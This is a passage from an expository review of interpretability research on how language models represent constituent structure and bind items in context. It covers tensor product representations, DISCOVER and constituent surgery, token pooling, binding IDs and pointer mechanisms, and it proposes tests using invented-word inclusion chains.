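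The common-ancestor test, from the HiBench benchmark, shows a different problem. On the set of questions that included this test, the correlation between predicted and actual depth was 0.91 at the best layer. The model originally answered 33 of 82 common-ancestor questions correctly. After the researchers removed the probes' directions, it still answered 17 of those 33 correctly and got 16 others right, so its total didn't change. When they removed random directions instead, it kept 24 of the original correct answers and gained 11. Removing the probes' directions evidently affected individual answers more than removing random ones did, but the unchanged total is no evidence that the model needed them for the task.

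Removing information tests whether a model needs it, but many kinds of damage can make an answer wrong. A more specific test would edit the activations so that they no longer represent daxes as blicks but still represent feps as wugs. The model should then stop accepting "every dax is a wug" and "every dax is a zorp", but still accept "every fep is a zorp".

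## Replacing and editing constituents inside a model

To make such a specific edit, an investigator has to know how a model's activations combine a class with its place in a premise. One way to find out is to write an equation for the activations, replace them with its output, and check whether the model still answers correctly. If it does, the terms of the equation show what to change to replace a word or move it to another position.

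### Multiplying fillers by roles

Paul Smolensky proposed *tensor product representations* in the late 1980s as a way for neural networks to store structured symbols. Take the fillers dog = (2, 1) and cat = (0, 3), and the roles subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). The *tensor product*, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. It arranges the results in a matrix with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role:

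dog ⊗ subject = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]

cat ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [0, 3]]

Here [[2, 0], [1, 0]] means the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). If we leave out the verb, "dog chases cat" is the sum of these two matrices, [[2, 0], [1, 3]]. In "cat chases dog" the fillers exchange roles, and the sum is [[0, 2], [3, 1]]. Adding the word vectors without roles would give (2, 4) for both sentences, so the sum would not show which animal was chasing the other.

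*Unbinding* recovers the filler of a given role. With these roles, we only need to multiply the matrix by the role vector:

[[2, 0], [1, 3]] (1, 0) = (2×1 + 0×0, 1×1 + 3×0) = (2, 1) = dog.

Multiplying by (0, 1) gives (0, 3), which is cat.

The calculation is this simple because the two role vectors have length one and are at right angles. Suppose the vector for object were (1, 1). "Dog chases cat" would then be [[2, 0], [4, 3]], and multiplying by (1, 0) would give (2, 4), the sum of the vectors for dog and cat. Multiplying by (1, −1) would give (2, 1), the vector for dog, because (1, −1) cancels anything bound to (1, 1) and leaves anything bound to (1, 0) unchanged. Exact unbinding is possible whenever no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Otherwise, unbinding is approximate but can still be accurate.

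In the taxonomy, "every dax is a blick" would be represented as dax ⊗ contained + blick ⊗ containing, and the representation of "every blick is a wug" would include blick ⊗ contained. Both premises use the same vector for blick. Fodor and Pylyshyn found this kind of shared constituent missing when "Mary as subject" and "Mary as object" are separate features. But the roles "contained" and "containing" are not enough to represent several premises at once, because "every dax is a blick" and "every fep is a wug" have the same sum as "every dax is a wug" and "every fep is a blick". The roles must also identify the premise, for example "contained class in the first premise".

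A model's activations are vectors, not matrices, so the full equation needs one more step:

activation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. W turns the table of products into a vector of the right length, and it can also rotate and stretch the result. Two codes that differ only in this way count as the same code, much as heights in feet and in metres count as the same measurements. It also means that the individual numbers in an activation need not have any obvious meaning.

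### Testing the equation on small networks

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether trained networks develop this code without anyone building it in. They used a method called DISCOVER, which McCoy and other colleagues had introduced in 2019:

1. Decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
2. Record the model's activations for many inputs, and train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the equation's output is as close to those activations as possible.
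3. For new inputs, replace the model's activations with the equation's output and let the rest of the model run.
4. Count how often the final output is entirely correct.

They first applied it to small networks that reverse lists of letters. One part of each network compresses the list into a single vector, and another writes the reversed list from that vector. They compared five sets of roles, which the table illustrates for the list Q, M, Z, C.

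| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right to left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Neighbouring letters | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the networks produced the right output at least 99.98% of the time in all ten training runs. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well and left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense for a reversal task. The bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, also did poorly.

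The poor scores show that the equation can't fit just any set of vectors. With left-to-right roles, for example, it requires that

vector(Q M Z) − vector(Q S) + vector(V S) = vector(V M Z),

and nothing in an ordinary network guarantees this. A larger number of roles doesn't guarantee success either. The neighbouring-letter scheme has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme only 21, yet bidirectional roles did better in all twelve combinations of four network designs and three tasks. Their lowest average was 97.3%. When McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant, the bag-of-words scheme worked at least reasonably well.

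### Sentences in seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a whole sentence, so McCoy and colleagues examined activations at the final full stop, the earliest token whose activation can contain information about every word. They took these activations from five layers in each of Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

They first trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's activation alone. It always reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" correctly. Its accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for more complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as a failure. They then gave this network the equation's output in place of the real activation. With subject, verb and object as the roles, accuracy remained perfect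 on the simple sentences. Bidirectional roles worked well for lists and complex sentences.

On complex sentences, roles based on grammar did substantially worse than roles based on word order, even when the researchers trained the reconstruction network to produce a grammatical analysis of the sentence. At least at the full stop, these models seem to store mainly word order.

The reconstruction network was also more accurate on the equation's output than on the activations it was trained on. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy on complex sentences rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the activations follow the code imperfectly and that the equation's output follows it more closely. But these results can't show whether the language models themselves use the code, because the reconstruction network is separate from them.

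### GPT-OSS on six tasks

To test whether GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, uses constituent structure as well as representing it, McCoy and colleagues fed the equation's output back into the model. The six tasks were doing arithmetic, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, making sentences passive, changing their tense, and turning them into questions. The model's own accuracy was 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the other four.

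Each syllogism had two premises and four possible conclusions, and the model had to return the first conclusion that followed. For example, it should conclude "No gamblers are polite agents" from "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters", where "painters" is the middle term.

The researchers replaced the activations for the whole problem at all 25 layers, leaving unchanged only the instructions and worked examples, which were identical every time. They compared roles that count positions with roles that describe the structure of the task, such as "adjective modifying the predicate noun in the second premise". They also tested whether each token's activation contains only that token or everything before it as well.

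The scheme that used task-specific roles and had every token carry all the earlier tokens gave the best results on all six tasks. GPT-OSS was almost as accurate with the equation's output as with its own activations, and the largest gap was 2.36%, on arithmetic. The scheme had more roles than its closest competitor on five of the tasks, which may have helped, but on syllogisms it did better with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

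These scores measure how often the answers are correct, not how often they match GPT-OSS's normal answers. On syllogisms, which the model gets wrong about a quarter of the time, the equation could preserve accuracy while changing which items the model gets wrong. An item-by-item comparison would show whether the equation also reproduces the model's mistakes, which would be better evidence that it captures how the model works.

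Each term in the equation's sum depends on one word and its role, so no term represents a fact that follows only from two premises together. Since GPT-OSS still solved the syllogisms about as often as before, it must have been able to combine the premises afterwards, while writing its answer. The result is therefore evidence about how the model represents premises, but little evidence about how it gets from them to a conclusion.

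### Constituent surgery

If the equation is right, an investigator can change one constituent by subtracting its term and adding another. In the example with dog and cat, replacing the object "cat" with "dog" gives

[[2, 0], [1, 3]] − [[0, 0], [0, 3]] + [[0, 2], [0, 1]] = [[2, 2], [1, 1]],

which is the matrix for "dog chases dog". In a real model, the starting point is the model's own activation, and the fitted equation supplies the terms to subtract and add. This is *constituent surgery*, which Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2020.

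Suppose an investigator working with the taxonomy replaces "blick" with "fep" in "every dax is a blick" and leaves the other premises alone. Exactly two of the twenty answers should change. The model should now reject "every dax is a blick" and accept "every dax is a fep". It should still accept that daxes are wugs and zorps, because feps are both. Swapping "dax" and "blick" in the original premise should change four answers. The model should now accept "every blick is a dax" and stop accepting that daxes are blicks, wugs or zorps. General damage to the activations is very unlikely to produce either pattern.

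Patching takes its replacement from another run of the model, while constituent surgery calculates it from an equation, so it does not need a run on the edited sentence. Distributed alignment search, which Rodriguez and colleagues used, trains directly for successful interventions. DISCOVER trains only to match the model's activations, so successful edits confirm a prediction that the equation was not optimised to make.

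McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each. On average, the model gave the answer appropriate to the edited input 90.3% of the time. Some edits replaced a filler. For instance, changing the 3 to an 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. In the programming task, changing which function the program called worked 95% of the time, and changing which list it used worked 96% of the time.

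Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic problem worked in 97.8% of cases, and moving a letter from one Python list to another worked in 95%. In the tense task, moving a description from the object of a sentence to its subject worked in 98.0% of cases for adjectives, 89.2% for prepositional phrases and 95.8% for relative clauses such as "who helped the doctor". Moving a relative clause could require its verb to change from singular to plural, and the edit counted as successful only if the model got this right.

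Making one change to a sentence requires editing the activations at many tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", every token from "spy" onwards may carry information about the spy, so the researchers edited the activations for "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop to replace the spy with an astronaut. The spy's role differed at each token because it combined the spy's position with the position of the token carrying the information.

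They then edited only the token whose filler or role they wanted to change. Replacing a filler still worked almost as well, but accuracy fell substantially when they changed a role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's own token and to spread information about structure over many tokens. Swapping "dax" and "blick" by editing only those two tokens might therefore fail even in a model that represents their roles well.

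Roles in a sentence usually go along with word order, so an edit might move a word to a new numerical position without changing its grammatical role. McCoy and colleagues checked this with pairs of edits like these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

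Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but they change its grammatical role in different ways. Each edit always worked on its own sentence type and never on the other, whereas the vectors for the two edits would be interchangeable if only word order mattered. The separation was less complete for relative clauses. When the edit moved an adjective towards the front of these sentences in the tense task, matching edits worked at least 98% of the time, but mismatched ones also worked 39% or 61% of the time, depending on the sentence type. Word order evidently accounts for part of the effect there.

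### Pairs withheld from the equation

An equation with separate vectors for fillers and roles can still end up as a list of unrelated pairs. If the filler and role vectors have enough dimensions, training can give every pair its own entry in the matrix, and W can assign an arbitrary vector to each. The vectors for "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" would have nothing in common, yet the equation would fit, and edits using pairs from its training could succeed.

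To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs while fitting the equation. For instance, they might fit it on lists where the letter C is never third, then test it on lists where C is third. The equation can predict the new combination if the network builds "C in third place" from a consistent vector for C and a consistent vector for third place, but it has no basis for doing so if the network gives every pair an unrelated vector.

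Guessing can succeed surprisingly often in this test. Suppose the list is A, M, C, D, Q, W and the pairs for A, C and D are new. A system that knows which letters are present can place M, Q and W correctly and distribute the other three at random. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to do so, and one is right. With n withheld pairs the baseline is therefore 1/n!:

| Withheld pairs in the example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
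|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from random placement | 100% | 50% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0.8% |

Only examples with several withheld pairs are informative. When just one pair is withheld, the remaining letter must go in the remaining place.

McCoy and colleagues checked the reasoning on two networks whose codes they had built. One used tensor products and the other gave every role-filler pair a random vector. The equation fitted both networks well when all the pairs were used to fit it, but only the tensor product network passed the test on withheld pairs.

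Most of the trained models passed too. Accuracy was well above the baseline for the seven language models' full stops, except at the first layer in some cases, and for all of GPT-OSS's six tasks except arithmetic. In the data used to tune the method, accuracy was 43% on arithmetic problems with two withheld pairs, 94% on syllogisms, and rounded to 100% on the other tasks. Random placement should score above 50% on those arithmetic problems, because exchanging two numbers that are multiplied together doesn't change the answer. Constituent surgery nevertheless worked well on arithmetic, which shows that successful edits alone don't establish a systematic code.

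These results depended on a penalty for using unnecessary dimensions in the equation. For the three language models on which the researchers tuned the penalty, accuracy on withheld pairs was at least 86% with it and 0% without it. A failure on withheld pairs may therefore come from how an investigator fits the equation and not from the model. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* describes a related test, which reconstructs vectors for unseen combinations of attributes by addition. In that test, signs of compositionality grew stronger in a transformer's deeper layers and then declined at the top layer.

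The pairs were withheld only when fitting the equation. GPT-OSS's training data presumably included the same nouns in those positions, so this does not test strong systematicity in Hadley's sense. McCoy and colleagues raise the possibility that networks build a systematic code only for combinations they have encountered. This would reconcile their results with the poor performance of many networks on words in new positions.

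### What a good fit leaves open

The experimenter has to supply the roles, so DISCOVER can miss a code that nobody thinks to try. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues described a version that learns its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues preferred tasks in which they could state the likely roles in advance.

A richer set of roles can also imitate a simpler one. Bidirectional roles record how many letters come before and after each letter. If a network uses only the number before, training can make the equation ignore the number after, and it will fit just as well. So a good fit shows that the equation captures the information the model needs, but the equation may also make distinctions that the model doesn't. An investigator could look for these extra distinctions by merging roles one at a time until accuracy falls. The same caution applies to GPT-OSS, because the researchers used a single set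 of roles for all its layers, and different layers may well contain different information.

A good fit also doesn't show how the model arrives at its activations. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that transformers calculate tensor products, and several other proposed ways of encoding fillers with their roles are special cases of the same equation.

These experiments also used a narrow range of inputs, drawn from fixed templates with limited vocabularies. For the withheld-pair test, the researchers restricted the inputs further, for instance to syllogisms with the same length and noun order. GPT-OSS was the only language model whose own answers they tested, partly because the work on it took over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

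To use the method on inclusion chains, an investigator would need many taxonomies built from the same invented words in order to fit the equation's vector for each word. Each word should ideally be a single token, as in the GPT-OSS tasks.

### Pooling tokens into words and phrases

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* by Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) examines whether a model treats the tokens of a word as one unit. Their method, Constituent-Aware Pooling, merges the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase at a chosen layer, and the model continues with the shorter sequence. If "mammal" consists of "m", "amm" and "al", one vector replaces three. The researchers reasoned that merging should do little harm if the model had already formed a stable representation of the whole word by that layer.

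They merged activations by taking the mean, the sum, the largest value in each dimension, or only the last token's activation. For phrases, a separate program identified the grammatical units. The models came from the GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had at most 8 billion parameters. The models had to name a word from its definition, give a synonym, or complete a sentence such as "cat is a type of" with a hypernym.

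The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers to the definition task that models lost when the researchers merged tokens into words.

| Model | Merging method | 1% of the way through the layers | 25% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | mean | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | last token | 23.1 | 19.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3B | mean | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
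| Qwen 3B | last token | 14.9 | 17.9 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Llama 8B | mean | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Llama 8B | last token | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 2B | mean | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 2B | last token | 98.5 | 88.5 | 62.7 | 8.3 |

Merging generally did the most harm in early layers, and merging whole phrases sharply reduced accuracy on synonyms and hypernyms. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models keep token-level detail and combine it gradually, rather than assembling meaning at any particular layer. They suggest tokenisation encourages this by leaving little overlap in information between neighbouring tokens, so merging them early discards details that later layers would have used.

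The differences between models are hard to interpret. Merging shortened the definitions by only about 3% on average for GPT-2 and Qwen, but by 9% or 10% for Gemma and Llama, whose tokenisers differ. Many GPT-2 and Qwen items may therefore have hardly changed, and scoring only items that contained a multi-token word would make the comparison fairer. Aljaafari and colleagues report that larger models are more fragile, but they also report that the 3-billion-parameter Llama was more vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter one. Before further training, no model got more than about a quarter of the definitions right, so the results describe a small and probably easy part of the data.

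Merging might also do damage simply because it produces activations unlike those the model normally encounters. To test this, Aljaafari and colleagues ran controls on three models they had fine-tuned for the definition task. Adjusting the merged vectors to their usual length made little difference in most cases. Grouping tokens at random did more damage than grouping them by word. A quarter of the way through the layers, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept 68.9% of its correct answers with word groups and 39.0% with random groups. In GPT-2 Large, the figures were 92.3% and 37.0%.

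The researchers take this as evidence that the damage reflects linguistic structure and not unfamiliar activations. The models do tolerate some groupings much better than others. But merging the tokens of a word is less harmful than merging unrelated tokens, which if anything suggests that a word's tokens already work partly as a unit. In another control, the researchers preserved the sequence's original length by repeating the merged vector at every token of the word, and the Llama model kept only 3.0% of its correct answers. They attribute this to the model's reliance on distinct information at each token, but repeated vectors may also be very unusual inputs for the later layers.

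### Whether the two results conflict

McCoy and colleagues found constituents that they could replace one at a time, while Aljaafari and colleagues found that merging constituents into single vectors often breaks the model. These findings can both be true because DISCOVER keeps the usual number of vectors and leaves each in its usual place, whereas after merging, later layers must extract several tokens' information from one place. Edits to GPT-OSS also suggest that the usual arrangement matters, since changing a word's role required edits at many tokens.

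Merging can even preserve every constituent. Suppose the activation for "dog" contains only dog ⊗ subject and the activation for "cat" only cat ⊗ object. Their sum is [[2, 0], [1, 3]], from which unbinding recovers both animals. Later layers might still fail, because they would read the dog and the cat from separate tokens. Keeping only the last token would lose the dog, unless the activation for "cat" already contained it. In the four models in the table, keeping only the last token nearly always did more harm than taking the mean. This would be expected if the models add up contributions from several tokens, but the mean also retains something from every token under many other codes.

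The experiments also had little overlap. Aljaafari and colleagues did not test GPT-OSS, and merging tokens into words would have changed nothing in their six tasks, because every word was already a single token. A direct comparison would require merging phrases in those sentences and checking whether the fitted equation could still identify each word and its role from the merged vector. If it could and GPT-OSS still failed, moving the constituents to one place would have caused the failure. If it could not, merging would have destroyed the constituents.

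## Testing how a model binds items introduced in the prompt

A model can have a usable vector for every class in a prompt and still fail to represent which classes the prompt pairs. Swapping "blick" and "wug" in "every dax is a blick" and "every fep is a wug" leaves the prompt with the same words, but it now states that every dax is a wug and every fep is a blick. To combine "every dax is a blick" with "every blick is a wug", a model must therefore keep dax paired with blick and fep with wug. Because the words are invented, it has to get these pairings from the prompt.

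### Tags that link items

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this problem with *binding IDs*, tags shared by the items that belong together. A typical prompt in their experiments said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They called the people entities and the countries attributes. Under their hypothesis, the activations for the pair numbered k are

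activation(entity) = f_E(entity) + b_E(k)

activation(attribute) = f_A(attribute) + b_A(k),

where f is a vector for the item's content and b is a vector for its tag. The tag has one form for entities and another for attributes, and the model can match the two. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's and then recalls the capital. In terms of role-filler codes, the tag is a role such as "member of the second pair".

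The hypothesis predicts what should happen if someone exchanges the tags of France and Thailand. To do this, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of countries in the second pair over 500 prompts and subtracted the average for countries in the first pair. Averaging over many countries removes their content and leaves the difference between the tags. They added this difference to the activation for France and subtracted it from the activation for Thailand. The possible results have different meanings:

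| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Alice's city becomes Bangkok and Bob's becomes Paris | the model matches people with countries by these tags |
| Neither answer changes | the model doesn't use these tags, or has the pairing stored elsewhere too |
| The model gives each city about half the time | the edit has erased the pairing without creating a new one |
| The model names a city in some third country | the edit has changed the content |

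In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the answers switched. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. The scoring compared only the two cities, so an intervention that merely destroyed the pairing information should have left accuracy near 50%. Exchanging the people's tags instead had the same effect, and exchanging both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 97%. Using random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

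Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the whole activation for a country with one from another prompt. The model then linked the new country to the person who had been paired with the original one, and its answer about the other person didn't change. In another test, they altered the model's position signals so that the two countries appeared to have swapped places in the text. The answers hardly changed, although the model slightly favoured whichever country seemed to come later.

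One experiment is closer to a chain of inference. In one example, the prompt placed Elizabeth in the capital of France. The question added that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. The model had to go from Elizabeth to France, from France to Paris and from Paris to tan. Exchanging tags reduced the accuracy of a 65-billion-parameter model from 73% for one person and 79% for the other to between 24% and 28%. A complete exchange should reduce accuracy to about that level, because a model that originally got a quarter of the answers wrong would now give the originally correct answer about a quarter of the time, so the later steps evidently used the altered pairing.

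Binding IDs appeared in all the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models that Feng and Steinhardt tested, and the interventions worked better in larger models. Tags also transferred between tasks. In a task with three pairs of people and countries, tags from a task about favourite foods gave 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and about 31% for random vectors. The model mixed up items whose tags were too similar, which may matter for a long list of premises.

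However, Tulu-13B did not use tags on multiple-choice questions. The option "Negative" came first in two prompts, with the label C in one and A in the other. If the model had used tags, the option's content and tag would have been the same in both prompts. Yet copying the activations from the end of that option's line switched the label the model gave. The activations for the option already contained its label, which Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*. In "every dax is a blick", the activation for "blick" could contain "dax" in the same way, so an investigator can't assume that a model will use tags for classes.

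### Order and pointers

Later work suggests that the tags record the order in which items appear. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In their account, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, then copies the marks for the character and container to the token for the drink. Given a question about a character and container, the model puts a second copy of their marks at the end of the prompt, and attention uses this copy to find the right drink. The researchers call this a *lookback*. The copy at the end is the *pointer*, the matching copy at the drink is the *address*, and the information stored with the address is the *payload*.

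One of their interventions distinguishes a pointer to the answer from the answer itself. In the original story, beer came first, coffee came second, and coffee was the correct answer. A second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so the correct answer was now the first drink, tea. The researchers patched the activation at the final token from the second story into the first. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching after layer 56 produced "tea", as expected if the model had already retrieved the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which was wrong for both stories, so the activation at those layers must have carried something like "the first drink". The test used 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly.

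A prompt may also state several relations for the same item. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that said, for instance, where each person came from and where they now lived. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the activation for a city reflected both the person it was linked to and the relation between them. Plotted along two directions, the activations formed a rough grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other. When the researchers moved an activation along the relation axis, the model became less likely to give the original answer and more likely to give the city for the next relation. Disturbing activations along random directions had little effect on accuracy.

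The grid reflects meaning as well as order, because cities linked to a person by relations with similar meanings had similar positions. An investigator could use this to check whether a model distinguishes "every dax is a blick" from "every dax resembles a blick".

### Three ways to find a partner

With only two pairs, "first" and "second" are enough to tell them apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of items and found that models combine three mechanisms:

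- The *positional* mechanism finds which group the question is about and retrieves the item from the group at that place in the list.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question and retrieves the item that goes with it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer's own token.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because models read from left to right, so in "Tim loves tea" the activation for "Tim" can't contain information about tea. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it copies a pointer to "Tim" from the "Tim" token to the "tea" token, then retrieves that pointer to answer the question.

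All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of prompts that make them give different answers. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers patched the final token's activation from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

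| What determines the answer | Information from the second prompt | Answer after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Positional mechanism | second in the list | jam |
| Lexical mechanism | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive mechanism | pointer to "pie" | pie |
| The patch has no effect | none | tea |

"Pie" was also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied the finished answer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which did not appear in the original prompt. Patching at the same layer no longer produced the second prompt's answer, but patching one layer later produced "cod". The earlier activation therefore held a pointer to the answer, and the original prompt had no "cod" for it to refer to.

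With 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer when it pointed to the start or end of the list. It accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there. The lexical mechanism dominated when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism dominated when it was the first. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

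Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote an equation for the combination. If the three mechanisms point to groups p, l and r, the score for the answer in group i is

score(i) = w_P N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_L(l)[i = l] + w_R(r)[i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ_p depends on the position. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore spreads its support over nearby groups, while the other two each support a single group. The weights w set how much each mechanism counts.

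For 20 groups, the equation's predictions scored an average of 0.95 for agreement with the answers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, on a scale where 1 means identical probability distributions. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving all 20 answers equal probability. The 0.95 measures agreement between average distributions, each based on 150 interventions, not the share of individual answers the equation predicts correctly.

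The researchers report this agreement only for 20 groups, so how it changes as the list grows is unknown. For lists of 3 to 20 groups, they instead report how often each mechanism determined the answer. As they added groups, position remained reliable at both ends of the list but became less reliable in the middle. The trend was largely the same when they padded the shorter lists with filler text to match the length of the longest, so it depends mainly on the number of groups.

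These results give another reason to shuffle the premises of an inclusion chain. If the premises follow the chain's order, a model asked what contains daxes may take its answer from the second premise instead of the first and say "wug" instead of "blick", and "wug" is also true. Results from two pairs may not apply to a taxonomy with many premises, because neither of two pairs is in the middle.

### Training conditions that produce tags

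Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out when symbolic mechanisms develop. Each input in their binding task had two entity-attribute pairs followed by one of the entities, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for which the answer is "tall". The actual experiments used arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so a network could not learn the answers in advance.

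Li and Webb estimated the tags from half of the entities by averaging the activations at the final token, separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. In each test on the other half, they subtracted one average and added the other. The *flip rate* is the share of tests in which the network then gave the attribute from the other pair. Because the test entities were new, a high flip rate can't come from content specific to the entities used to estimate the tags.

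| Training condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Any token can be an entity or an attribute | 100% |
| Every token is always an entity or always an attribute | 44% |
| Vocabulary of five | 23% |
| Larger vocabularies | at or near 100% |
| Network without attention | 100% |

Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than the design of the network. Their test for tokens restricted to one role swaps the two sets, so that tokens seen only as entities become attributes, which makes it resemble Hadley's strong systematicity. The 44% is ambiguous, though, because a network that can't do the task at all with the roles reversed will have a low flip rate whether or not it uses tags.

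The main task was to continue a pattern of the form ABA or ABB, and the flip rate here measured how often an intervention made the network follow the other pattern. It was near 0% after training on 200 examples and reached 100% with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 50, the network was about 95% accurate when its flip rate was still 0%, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. Accuracy could therefore be misleading, because a network can generalise to new examples by some other method long before it develops the mechanism that the intervention detects.

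The binding experiment has a narrower scope than its flip rates may suggest. The first pair always occupied the first two places, so the experiment could not distinguish "first pair" from "first two tokens". Feng and Steinhardt's position test separates these possibilities in large models, but Li and Webb had no equivalent test for their small networks.

### Separate access and the middle term

The swap tests are good evidence for one kind of separate access, since investigators can change either an item's content or its partner alone, and the model's answers change to match. But a tag indicates only that two items belong together. A model that stored "dax" and "blick" with matching tags would still need to represent the relation between them and which class contains the other.

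Tags also don't explain how a model connects two statements through their middle term. In "every dax is a blick" and "every blick is a wug", "dax" and the first "blick" would share one tag, and the second "blick" and "wug" would share another. To get from dax to wug, the model has to find the first "blick" by its tag, recognise that the second "blick" is the same class, and use the second tag to find "wug". Gur-Arieh and colleagues never tested this, because no item appeared twice in their lists. Dai and colleagues say they did not study items that change from entity to attribute during a text.

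*Slot Machines* (2026) suggests where a model might have trouble. It included tests with sentences where two people had different relations to the same object, such as preparing food and eating it. Models often failed when they had to store both relations at the object's token, but most were nearly perfect when each relation had its own sentence. An inclusion chain resembles the easier case because each premise mentions "blick" separately. However, the food was the object of both sentences, whereas "blick" changes from the containing class to the contained one.

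### Relations whose sides can be exchanged

None of these experiments tests whether a model distinguishes "every A is a B" from "every B is an A". In "Alice lives in France", only Alice could be the resident, so the model doesn't need to record which item is on which side. In an additional experiment with names, countries and hobbies, Feng and Steinhardt asked for each kind of item in turn, but the wording of each question indicated which kind to retrieve. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also drew the items for each position from a separate set.

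The stories by Prakash and colleagues come closer, because some of them state that Bob can observe Carla, which differs from saying that Carla can observe Bob. But the reported intervention changed whether one character could observe the other and did not swap their roles. In the task by Li and Webb, the same token could be an entity in one prompt and an attribute in another, but the question always gave the entity and asked for the attribute. A network that returned the queried token's partner would get every answer right. Given the taxonomy, it would return "blick" for "dax" and "dax" for "blick", and would accept the relation in both directions.

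An adequate test would use the same invented words on both sides and ask about both directions. It would also need two edits, one that changes which classes go together and one that reverses a premise. The table shows the correct answers for the premises "every dax is a blick" and "every fep is a wug".

| Does it follow that... | No edit | Exchange blick and wug between premises | Reverse the first premise |
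|---|---|---|---|
| every dax is a blick? | yes | no | no |
| every blick is a dax? | no | no | yes |
| every dax is a wug? | no | yes | no |
| every fep is a wug? | yes | no | yes |
| every fep is a blick? | no | yes | no |

If the first edit works and the second doesn't, the investigator has found how the model represents the pairs but not how it represents their direction. The investigator could construct the second edit by comparing a class's activations when it contains another class with its activations when another class contains it. The vectors should come from one set of words and the tests from another, with random vectors of equal length as a control. Some premises should read "blicks include all daxes", because otherwise the contained class always comes first and the edit might change only word order. Constituent surgery on GPT-OSS suggests that changing a role may require edits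 at several tokens.

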